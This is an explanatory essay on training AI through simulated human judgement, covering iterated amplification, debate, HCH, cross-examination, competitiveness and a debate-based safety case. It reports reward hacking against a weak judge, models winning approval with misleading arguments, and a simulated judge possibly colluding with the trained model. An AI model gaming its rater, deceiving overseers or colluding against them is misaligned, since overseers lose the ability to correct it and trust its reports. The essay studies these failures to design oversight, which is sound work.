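# The cost of training AI through simulated human judgement: iterated amplification, debate and inaccessible information

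## What it means to optimise through human judgement

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot fully check. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed iterated amplification, in which a model learns to predict the answers a person would give with help from copies of the model. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and training rewards the one that persuades a judge. Under both methods, a system learns to produce what a human would say or approve, so it serves the user's actual goal only through that human's judgement.

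### Training signals and where they fail

Current AI models are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score, called the training signal, and an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many repetitions, the model becomes good at getting high scores. Whether it also becomes good at the task depends on how accurately the score measures performance on the task.

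Some tasks are easy to score reliably. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of Go, where anyone who knows the rules can see who won, even if they couldn't understand the moves. It contrasts this with a system that makes long-term economic decisions. The results arrive years too late to train on, so someone has to estimate in advance how good each decision is.

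Developers usually get such estimates through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare outputs and the model trains towards the outputs they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad, but they already struggle with fairly mundane work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The raters could search the web, and their judgements matched the labels of more careful raters 75.1% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine matched those labels 87.7% of the time. Professional fact-checkers would presumably have done better than the people recruited online, but a developer who trained on these people's ratings would be using a signal that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

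Wrong scores also do more damage than their frequency suggests, because training steers the model towards answers that are scored too highly. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave the example of a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength. It soon becomes a bad player, because it learns whatever tricks beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem, known as reward hacking, in a language model trained on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model acted as the judge, and the reward was the share of its eight votes that accepted the solution. In the run where the judge worked without help, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The researchers could see the fall because they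 had the correct answers, which they kept out of training, but developers working on a task with no answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the general problem using a function f that people want computed but cannot compute themselves. They need a training process that teaches a model to compute f, and a way to check afterwards that it does. Work on these two problems is called scalable oversight. Much of it relies on answers that are easier to check than to find. For example, someone who has solved a hard logic puzzle can give the true and false values that satisfy it, and a reader can verify them line by line. Most decisions that people would like to delegate don't come with answers that can be checked this easily.

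### Two ways to choose a plan

Suppose an industrial pump maker asks an AI system to choose the company's strategy for the next five years from four candidate plans. For each one, the system can predict how much value the plan will add to the company and how a careful manager would rate it out of ten after reading the proposal and thinking it over. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Predicted gain over five years | Predicted rating |
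|---|---|---|
| Build a second factory | £40 million | 7 |
| Borrow heavily to buy a rival | £25 million | 8 |
| Reprice every contract by a method no manager can follow | £70 million | 3 |
| Bill customers for repairs they do not need | £75 million | 0 |

One design picks the plan with the highest number in the middle column. This is direct optimisation, which chooses actions by their predicted effect on the goal rather than through a model of a human judge. The other design picks the plan with the highest number in the right-hand column. The manager is then the overseer, the person (alone or with AI helpers) whose answers or judgements supply the training signal.

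Direct optimisation chooses the fraud because the goal as written counts only money, and fraud makes the most. The company could add penalties for fraud, bribery and running down the pension fund, but the people writing the list would have to anticipate every trick, and a capable system will know more tricks than they do. The manager can give the fraud a zero without any list. The main argument for optimising through human judgement is that nobody has to write down in advance everything the company cares about. Christiano also expected the approach to fail more mildly. A manager who rates carelessly gets mediocre plans, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal uses all of its ability to pursue that goal.

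The manager rates the plans before anyone carries them out. This matters because a rating at the end of the five years would reward any plan that left the manager pleased, including cooking the books. A proposal to cook the books scores badly when the manager rates it in advance, at least if the proposal admits to it. Rating in advance leaves less room for deception, but a misleading proposal can still win a high rating.

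The other rows show the drawback of the second design. The system buys the rival because the manager likes that plan best. It predicts that the factory would earn £15 million more, but that prediction has no influence on its choice. It also passes over the repricing scheme, the best of the honest plans, because the manager cannot follow the reasoning behind it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described the same dilemma using the example of an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they do not understand and permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do for them.

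The manager can't rely on the system's own forecasts of what each plan will earn. The system was trained to answer questions with the same kind of signal, which rewards answers that an overseer finds convincing, and the manager has no independent way to check a five-year forecast. Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for information that a model has but nobody can train it to report.

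### Who does the judging

So far the manager has been a single careful person. In practice, three arrangements can fill the role, and each goes wrong in a different way.

With a human in the loop, a real person reads and rates each plan, so the ratings are at least the person's own. But a manager can read only four proposals in an afternoon, and training may need many thousands of ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and often offline, meaning that people supply them in a batch beforehand and cannot react to what the model later learns to do.

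Developers therefore tend to replace the person with a simulated human, a learned model that predicts what a person would answer or how they would judge. RLHF commonly does this with a reward model, which learns from human ratings and then scores new outputs alone. Debate probably needs the same substitution, according to *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, because each round would otherwise have to wait for a human. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggests a partial substitution, in which the model replaces the human for a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is more confident.

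A simulated human is useful only so far as it responds as the person would, which is hard to guarantee. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge the same kind of debate, on scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because about half of the human judges started from a false belief by design, which left them much more room to improve, and the models were general-purpose systems not trained to imitate the participants. Still, a procedure that helps people may not help a model that takes their place.

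The third arrangement keeps the person and adds AI helpers. Jain and colleagues call this amplified oversight and tested a version of it on their fact-checking task. They accepted the AI rater's verdict where its confidence was high and sent the remaining 280 sentences to people, who scored 71.3% on them, against the AI's 60.5%. The combination scored 89.3% over the whole set, and 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI had found. But when the assistant displayed its own verdict and confidence, people relied on it too heavily, including where it was wrong. The evidence also stopped helping the raters as they gained practice.

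For the pump maker, a helper of this sort might find the rival's hidden debts and so lower the manager's rating of the purchase from 8 to 4. Helping the manager appreciate the repricing scheme is harder, because the helper has to explain an argument and not just report a fact. Iterated amplification and debate are both attempts to extend such help to questions far beyond what a person could judge alone.

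### Competitiveness

A safe system does little good if nobody would choose to use it. Competitiveness measures how close an aligned system, one that tries to do what its users want, comes to the cost and capability of the best system built without that constraint. Hubinger calls a method training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. The pump maker's system could fail the first test by needing too many hours of managers' time, or the second by repeatedly passing over the £70 million plan. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes a similar distinction between cost and performance and adds the date, since a method that takes years longer to get working may arrive too late to matter.

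Christiano treats competitiveness as a requirement. He called it "a key desideratum" in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, and has said elsewhere that the share of resources that goes on alignment should shrink towards zero as systems grow more capable. He gives two reasons. First, if alignment makes systems much less capable, the strongest systems will belong to whoever is willing to skip it, and preventing that takes an agreement among all the serious developers, across national borders. Second, it is fairly easy to see that a method falls short of full competitiveness but very hard to see how far short it will fall, so researchers who accept "a bit worse" can easily end up with something much worse.

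Others would settle for less. Christiano guessed in the same conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is more pessimistic than he is about aligning AI, would be readier to accept a system that does one thing, such as copying a strawberry without wrecking anything else. In *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Kokotajlo rates iterated amplification as weak on both cost and performance but thinks it might be good enough if AI progress is abrupt, because the system would then need only enough ability to start improving itself rapidly. Irving told 80,000 Hours that methods two to ten times slower than the alternative might be usable during a temporary pause in the race between laboratories. These positions all depend on the size of the shortfall. A twofold slowdown might be tolerable during a pause, but a system that cannot use most of what it has learned probably would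 not be.

What does a system lose when it chooses by predicting human judgement rather than results? Can better training recover that loss while keeping the human judgement that made the design attractive?

### Who works on these methods in 2026

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a research group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. Amplification and debate fall under one of their several research areas, and the founders say any of their bets could fail. They want a principled reason, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect that a given method will work on it. Irving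 thinks no such reason exists for any oversight method now in use.

The large laboratories still rely on oversight by AI. Irving describes their plans as training a model to have a good character, using models to supervise models as capabilities grow, and monitoring the results closely. Google DeepMind produced the fact-checking study and the mathematics experiment. Anthropic reported in April 2026 on whether its model Claude could find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The weak model stood in for humans, and the strong model for systems much smarter than humans. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for each generation of models to judge the training of the next, which would mean that a machine supplied most of the training signal.

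## Iterated amplification: training a model to predict a human with helpers

The pump maker's manager would better judge the purchase of the rival if a few assistants each looked into one part of it. In iterated amplification, the assistants are copies of the model being trained, so they can help with harder questions as the model improves.

### One round of training

Amp(H, M) denotes a human H working with several copies of a model M. Each round of training consists of amplification followed by distillation.

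During amplification, H receives a question and asks a copy of M a sub-question whose answer would help. After reading the reply, H can ask more sub-questions before answering the original question. During distillation, the developers train M to give H's final answer without asking sub-questions. The new M then replaces the old one for the next round.

At the start M answers at random, so H ignores it and answers the questions a person can answer unaided. M learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into parts that M has learned to answer. M learns to copy these answers too, and the process repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this as training M on a moving target, since Amp(H, M) improves whenever M does.

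This works only while H with helpers does better than a single copy of M, though the margin can be small. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, M still has something to learn. But after distillation, M tends to be slightly worse than the system it copies. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* therefore states that each round has to gain more from the helpers than it loses in distillation.

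M is trained without an answer key or a list of goals. To compare two plans, H has to decide how much a redundancy matters relative to a rise in profit, and M learns such value judgements along with the rest of the answer. M is supposed to learn the manager's zero for fraud in the same way, without a written rule.

### A tree of 781 steps

Suppose the manager asks whether to buy the rival and splits this into five sub-questions: what its factories are worth, what it owes, whether its customers would stay, whether regulators would allow the sale, and what else the money could do. Each of these splits into five more. What the rival owes, for example, depends on its bank loans, pensions, leases, lawsuits and warranty claims. If the splitting continues until there are four levels below the original question, the whole tree contains

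1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

questions, each small enough for one person to deal with in one sitting, given the answers from the level below. At fifteen minutes each, they would take a person about 195 hours, or five working weeks.

Training never requires anyone to work through this tree, because each model stands in for everything beneath it.

| Model | What it learns to copy | Human-sized steps behind its answer |
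|---|---|---|
| M₁ | H alone | 1 |
| M₂ | H with five calls to M₁ | 6 |
| M₃ | H with five calls to M₂ | 31 |
| M₄ | H with five calls to M₃ | 156 |
| M₅ | H with five calls to M₄ | 781 |

From M₂ onwards, every training answer takes one human-sized step and five calls to the previous model, however large the tree behind it has grown. Six more rounds would extend the tree to ten levels below the root and about 12 million steps, but each training answer would still take the same amount of work. When training ends, the company can use M₅ like any other model and get an answer in one go, without running the tree.

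M₅ can't match the tree on every problem, because it has to reach in one quick pass an answer that would take the tree five weeks, and some problems have no such shortcut. In the *Guide*'s example, a large enough tree of people could play perfect chess by examining every line of play, but no model trained in this way could.

Training also still takes a lot of human time. The company needs example answers to every kind of question in the tree, including minor ones about leases and warranty claims, because M will be given all of them as sub-questions. If each of the five rounds used 100,000 examples, the human-sized steps alone would take 125,000 hours, more than sixty years of one manager's working time.

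### HCH, the idealised limit

If distillation were perfect and the rounds continued forever, training would settle on a model M* that satisfies M* = Amp(H, M*). M* would answer exactly as a person who can consult M* would. Each answer that person gets from M* is again the answer of a person who can consult M*, so the model behaves like a person consulting people who consult further people, without end. Christiano calls this infinite tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". If the people at the fourth level have to answer without help, the tree is reduced to the 781 steps.

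Nobody could build HCH, since Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. It is useful as a description of the goal of the training, because people can ask whether they would want the result even if everything worked. Hubinger argues for the safety of HCH on the grounds that only people do the thinking in the tree, and the developers can choose and instruct those people. He grants that many well-meaning people might still carry out a bad policy together. How capable HCH would be depends on whether people can always split a hard question into easier ones, which is much disputed.

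### Where the simulated human comes in

No company will pay for sixty years of a manager's time, so the developers simulate H as well. Christiano and colleagues do this by training a second model, H′, to predict which sub-question H would ask next and what H would answer once the replies are in. Four processes then run at the same time.

1. H answers a sample of questions with M's help, and the system records each of H's decisions.
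2. H′ learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a much larger number of questions with M's help.
4. M learns to reproduce the answers from this third process.

M therefore learns from Amp(H′, M) and never directly from H. H's remaining job is to keep H′ accurate throughout training, because as M improves, it gives new kinds of replies that H has not seen before, and H′ has to predict how H would respond to them.

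M predicts what a person with helpers would say, so it would be a simulated human even if a real person took every step. With H′, M predicts the output of a model that itself predicts a person. Any difference between H′ and H directly enters M's training data.

Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need far less data than M would need to learn the same task from human answers. H′ only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, which can't be harder than answering the whole question without help.

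### The experiments of 2018

They tested this on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, M gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a particular item ends up after, say, 12 shuffles. H splits this into two questions, asking where the item goes after six shuffles and then where an item in that position goes after six more. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle, so repeated splitting eventually leads to questions H can answer by lookup. The other puzzles involved working out a variable from a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which labelled point belongs to the same cluster as a given one.

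In the distance puzzle, H has to find the first stop on the shortest route to a destination. H asks M this question, gets a second candidate (sometimes just a random neighbour of the starting point), and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. An ordinary program built this way would call itself for ever, but amplification can use it because a decomposition only has to produce an answer slightly better than M's own first guess.

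In these experiments, H was a short hand-written program instead of a person. H′ learned to imitate it from 6,000 queries for the chain of definitions, the fewest of any task, and from 24,000 for the distances in a network, the most. Ordinary supervised learning, the baseline, trained a model on correct answers to the full questions and took tens of millions of examples. M reached similar accuracy in at most modestly more training steps, without training on the correct answer to any question that H could not look up.

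The computation per question roughly doubled because the system had to produce its own training answers, each of which took 3 to 10 calls to both M and H′. The factor of two depends on the researchers' choice to train on each answer about ten times before discarding it. If they had used each answer once, generating answers would have taken about ten times as much computation as learning from them. M also processed each puzzle once and then answered many questions about it, which sped up training about tenfold.

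These results show that the loop can be stable without an answer key, and that tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, or fewer, can replace tens of millions of labels. They are weak evidence of how much data and computation it would take to simulate a person. A short program split the questions, the same way every time and without errors, so H′ had only to learn its few rules. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, and that a realistic H′ might require a high-quality language model. That requirement was a serious obstacle in 2018 and is much less of one now, although a model that writes fluent English can still judge a takeover differently from the manager it is meant to imitate.

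### Copying the answer or winning approval

The 2018 experiments used the imitation version of the method, which trains M to reduce the difference between its answer and the one that Amp(H, M) wrote. In the approval version, M writes an answer, H rates it with the help of other copies of M, and M learns by reinforcement to write answers that get high ratings.

A model trained to imitate would propose the pump maker's repricing scheme only if the manager, working with helpers, would have thought of it. A model trained for approval could come up with the scheme itself, and the manager and helpers would only need to recognise that it is good. People are often better at recognising a good idea than at having one, so Hubinger thinks the approval version may be more capable. For the same reason, M may learn more from a rating than from a comparison with a finished answer, though he adds that a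 powerful language model measuring the distance between two answers might provide as much information.

But a misleading proposal can also win approval, for example one that leaves out the rival's debts. Hubinger points out that training for approval also changes the limit of the process. Imitation tends towards HCH, which contains only people, while approval tends towards a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person who relies on earlier models for advice, so trusting the tree would require knowing how all those models behave. H could instead write an answer before seeing M's and rate M's only by how close it comes. This would bring back HCH as the limit but give up the chance of M finding a better answer.

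*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) draws much the same contrast between imitating an expert's reasoning and recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, people judge outcomes with help from AI systems they trained on easier judging tasks. The paper treats both methods as forms of iterated amplification. Imitating the reasoning should produce systems that people can understand and trust more easily, whereas recursive reward modelling requires people only to evaluate results. Cohen and Hutter defend imitation more strongly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could wipe out humanity, and explain why they think each fails.

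It is still unclear whether imitation can be competitive. Christiano has guessed that the approval version can probably use the full capability of its learning algorithm, but that the imitation version probably can't.

### When the overseer outgrows the model

Part of his reason is that imitation goes wrong when the imitator is less capable than the person it imitates. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his early blog on AI control, Christiano considers a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The appeal is that a perfect copycat wouldn't try to take over the world unless its user would.

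He then imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does. What should it do to imitate the person as closely as possible?

By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person most closely if it knocks the blocks over every time, even though the person wants it to stack them slowly. The person knocks the blocks over in one trial out of twenty but never stacks them slowly. Statisticians often compare two patterns of behaviour by their Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is the logarithm of 20 if the robot always fails, but infinite if the robot has any chance of stacking slowly. An observer trying to tell the two apart could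 also identify the robot as soon as it stacked slowly.

Amplification makes this situation hard to avoid. In the 781-step example, the amount of thinking behind the overseer's answers grows about fivefold each round, while M stays the same size. Eventually M can't reproduce what the overseer does, and its behaviour depends on how the training signal scores imperfect copies. Suppose the amplified manager writes a full appraisal of a takeover 95% of the time and otherwise replies that the matter needs more study. M can't produce the full appraisal, but it could give a rough, useful estimate. Because the amplified manager never gives rough estimates, M would score best under strict imitation by replying that every takeover needs more study.

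How the model fails depends on the measure. Language models usually train on a version of the divergence taken in the opposite direction, which penalises a model for leaving out things the person does. Such a model would be more likely to produce something that reads like a full appraisal but contains mistakes. Another fix is to use a measure that counts slow stacking as close to fast stacking. This is fairly easy with blocks, because one can compare their final positions. With written advice, someone has to judge how similar two answers are in the ways that matter, and a system trained on those judgements is already close to the approval version.

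Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in his Arbital essay, where he recommends falling back on maximisation, for example by training the model to get the highest score from a rater who judges how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that researchers really understand, but he still wants to look for ways to repair direct imitation, because maximisation brings back the risk that the model will game its rater. So the safety argument for HCH, which assumes near-perfect copying, is weakest for the very strong overseers that amplification is meant to produce.

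### Amplification in language models

The most direct application to language models came three years after the puzzles. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts. They didn't need to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which after the first round was a set of earlier summaries. Having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data over 50 times more expensive.

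Readers of the book rated the best version's summaries 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time, but on average the summaries were much worse than those written by people. Mistakes built up on the way to the top of the tree, and some came from splitting the book into sections. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model was given too little of the chapter to tell and reported a proposal of marriage. Training on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels.

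Wu and colleagues also compared imitation with approval, using a smaller model and only the lowest-level passages. A model that started from 5,000 human-written summaries and then trained for approval on 5,000 human choices did about as well as one that copied 10,000 summaries. With 10,000 summaries and 10,000 choices, training for approval did clearly better than copying 20,000 summaries. People made the choices three times as fast as they wrote summaries. This fits the argument that judging is easier than producing. However, the passages were short enough for the judges to read in full, so a misleading summary was unlikely to fool them.

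The researchers left out the last distillation, which would have trained one model to go directly from book to summary. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) at once, and the lowest level of the tree already used most of the computing. Without that distillation, their system still had to run the whole tree for every new book.

More recent systems have been trained by a method with the same name but no human in the loop. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five openly available models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that a small team had trained by "iterated distillation and amplification" in about 75 days. In the amplification step, the model uses more computation on a question, for example by reasoning at length, checking its answers or sampling several of them. Distillation then trains it to reach the better answer with less computation. Deep Cogito's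 *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters. The company calls the method an alignment strategy, but nobody in the loop it describes chooses the sub-questions or weighs the replies, so the value judgements that H was supposed to contribute would have to come from somewhere else.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the term "amplification" even more loosely. In its "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, a larger model from DeepSeek carries out tasks with software tools, and a smaller model learns from 5 million records of the results. The help comes from a stronger model, not from copies of the smaller one, so repeating the process only helps until the smaller model catches up.

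Without a teacher or a person, the gain in each round has to come from the amplification step. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) supports this, finding that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs mostly left its traits unchanged or weakened them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers it plausible that a loop with effective amplification could quickly make language models far more capable, as a similar loop did with the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

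Other researchers keep the tree and run it whenever someone asks a question. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that stores a long document outside the model and lets the model call copies of itself on parts of the document. Existing models could do this with prompting alone, and a model with 8 billion parameters got better at it with a little training. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied the theoretical limits of a version in which each copy sees only its own sub-question and returns only its answer. They proved that copies that each have room for a text of length S can together carry out any computation whose number of steps is exponential in S. A model working in a single text would need exponentially more room.

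This is encouraging for HCH, whose members also have little time and see only a small part of the problem. But the proof doesn't limit the total amount of text the copies write, and the tree may have to be exponentially deep. The proof also splits a computation into the mechanical steps of a simple computer, which is not how a manager would divide up a takeover. Yang and colleagues trained models on worked examples of recursive search for logic puzzles and for Go on a four-by-four board. In the Go experiment, an exact solver generated the examples, so a program again did H's job.

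## Debate: training models to win over a predicted judge

Debate gives the overseer two rival models, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whereas amplification gives the overseer helpers who answer sub-questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they found the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

### The rules of the game

Two copies of the model in training, usually called Alice and Bob, debate a question. Each gives an answer, and the answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The model plays against itself many times, and training makes winning statements more likely. Go programs such as AlphaZero became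 stronger than any human player through similar self-play, with the winner determined by the rules of Go instead of a judge.

Suppose the pump maker's manager asks which plan to choose. Alice recommends buying the rival, and Bob recommends the factory. Alice objects that the factory needs planning permission, which takes four years. Bob replies that the company already owns a site with permission. The manager, who is the judge, may have felt sure about the purchase before Bob replied. The debate therefore continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

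A debater who changes position loses. If Alice switched to recommending the repricing scheme, Bob should win, because the factory was already a good enough argument against the purchase. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, however strong the others sound. People don't normally argue like this, and Irving and colleagues expect some judges to need explicit instructions to ignore a debater's impressive point once a minor one has been refuted. Without these rules, a debate would have to cover every consideration on both sides.

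After training, the model can answer without a debate. Whether its answers are true depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say must be tested in each setting. The training could produce a skilled liar if the claim fails. If it holds, honesty should be the winning strategy, and they hope the debaters will be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

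### One path through the tree

The takeover question broke down into a tree of 781 small questions. Amplification uses answers to all of them, though earlier models supply most of those answers. A debate visits one question on each level. Alice answers the main question and gives the five sub-answers behind it. Bob disputes one, such as the figure for the rival's debts. Alice supports that figure with five more, for loans, pensions, leases, lawsuits and warranty claims, and Bob disputes one of those. After Bob has made four such choices, they reach a question that the manager can settle in fifteen minutes, and nobody has to rule on the other 780.

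If Alice's main answer is wrong, then either a sub-answer is wrong or the sub-answers don't support the conclusion. Bob can attack whichever it is, and the same holds at every level below. If Alice is right at every level, Bob has no error to attack. So if Alice expects Bob to debate well, her best strategy is to start with the truth. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game of Go between two professionals. The game follows only one of an astronomical number of possible lines of play, but the winner is probably the better player. Judging a whole answer from one line of argument likewise depends on both debaters being good. If Bob disputes a sub-answer that is true, the judge won't discover a lie elsewhere in Alice's argument.

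Debate handles widely branching questions better than amplification does. If the pump maker had 1,024 candidate plans and the manager could compare only two at a time, an amplification tree would need ten levels of comparisons to find the best. In a debate, Alice names a plan and Bob gets one chance to name a better one. The manager also doesn't have to think of the right sub-questions, because Bob looks for the weak point in Alice's plan. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if its developers trained the part that asks sub-questions as an adversary.

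### What a simple judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then ask which yes-or-no questions a debate between perfect players would get right.

| What H sees | The answer is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H accepts it | P |
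| One statement from Alice | some statement makes H accept | NP |
| A statement and Bob's reply | some statement makes H accept, whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| A long exchange, of polynomial length | Alice has a winning move at each turn, whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

P contains the questions H can answer alone, and NP contains those where H can check a supplied solution. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that any PSPACE problem can take the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…", which describes a debate.

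Counting prime numbers shows how debate can let a judge settle a question without doing the whole computation. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and if the two add up to her false total, at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a thousand rounds would settle a count over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, more than any computer could check individually.

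Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The results suggest that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit what a model can learn to do. But they assume that the judge never makes mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Plain debate can only settle questions in PSPACE, partly because a lying debater only has to be consistent with what is in the short transcript. Suppose Alice argues that the pump maker can afford the rival because "it owes £20 million". If Bob disputes the figure, Alice can say it means bank loans. If Bob accepts the figure but disputes the conclusion, Alice can say it means everything the rival owes. Either reply sounds fine in the debate where she gives it.

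Cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Christiano added in 2020, prevents this kind of evasion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines it as letting the debaters and the judge question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. This is easy with language models, because deleting the earlier messages gives a fresh copy. Bob can ask one copy of Alice what "owes" means before the answer matters to the debate. Alice must then either stick to one meaning, which exposes the false step, or contradict itself.

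With cross-examination, debate can settle questions in NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be far too long to write down in a debate, but the copies can still answer questions about any line of it. Their answers will be consistent only if Alice settled on the whole proof in advance.

### An early test with handwritten digits

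Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on pictures. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, one always arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels. It had been trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random.

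| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if any wrong guess counts for the liar | Honest wins if the liar must name one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. With four pixels, most of the gain disappears if the liar can change its story during the debate. This fits the argument for cross-examination, which also works by forcing a liar to commit to a story early.

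The experiment tested the game more than the training, because the debaters were untrained search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. A dishonest debater could still do well by claiming that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9, probably because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't show the gap where an 8 would have had a stroke.

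### The simulated judge

Irving and colleagues expected to save human time by training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They argued that this model could be weaker than the debaters and need less data, because judging is easier than debating. Developers could check the model by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same debates.

The debaters also have to predict which statements the judge will accept, since only those can win. Training against a simulated judge therefore rewards bad arguments that the simulation accepts, even if a person would reject them.

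In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show about such a judge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs, written at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

- H is human judgement, which could be an average over several people.
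- S is the simulated judge, a model that imitates H and decides who wins.
- M is a computation that nobody can afford to run. It would split every claim in every possible way, follow each part to the bottom and ask a judge, real or simulated, about every question there.

M is much larger than the 781-question tree, which used only one way of splitting each question. If there were ten ways to split each question into five parts, four levels of splitting would produce 50⁴, or 6.25 million, questions at the bottom. At fifteen minutes each, answering them would take a person about 800 working years. Debate is supposed to give the same answer as M while asking the judge only one of those questions.

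The safety case needs M because nobody has a set of correct answers to the questions that matter. Buhl and colleagues argue first that a well-trained debater gives nearly the same answers as M, and then that M's answers are mostly true. The second step depends on S in three ways.

First, H must not be systematically wrong about the questions that debates end with. Developers could test this in mathematics, where they know the answers. Elsewhere they could only look for known biases, and nobody knows how small the error would have to be. Second, S must not differ systematically from H. The two errors can add up, so if people are wrong on 3% of questions and S differs from them on another 2%, S may be wrong on 5%. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judges but not the weaker models, which suggests testing S on whole debates as well as on plain questions.

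Buhl and colleagues worry most that S might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained. Since S doesn't need superhuman abilities, they hope developers could use a model that tests show to be incapable of this. A fairly weak judge has this advantage, but it may also imitate a careful person poorly.

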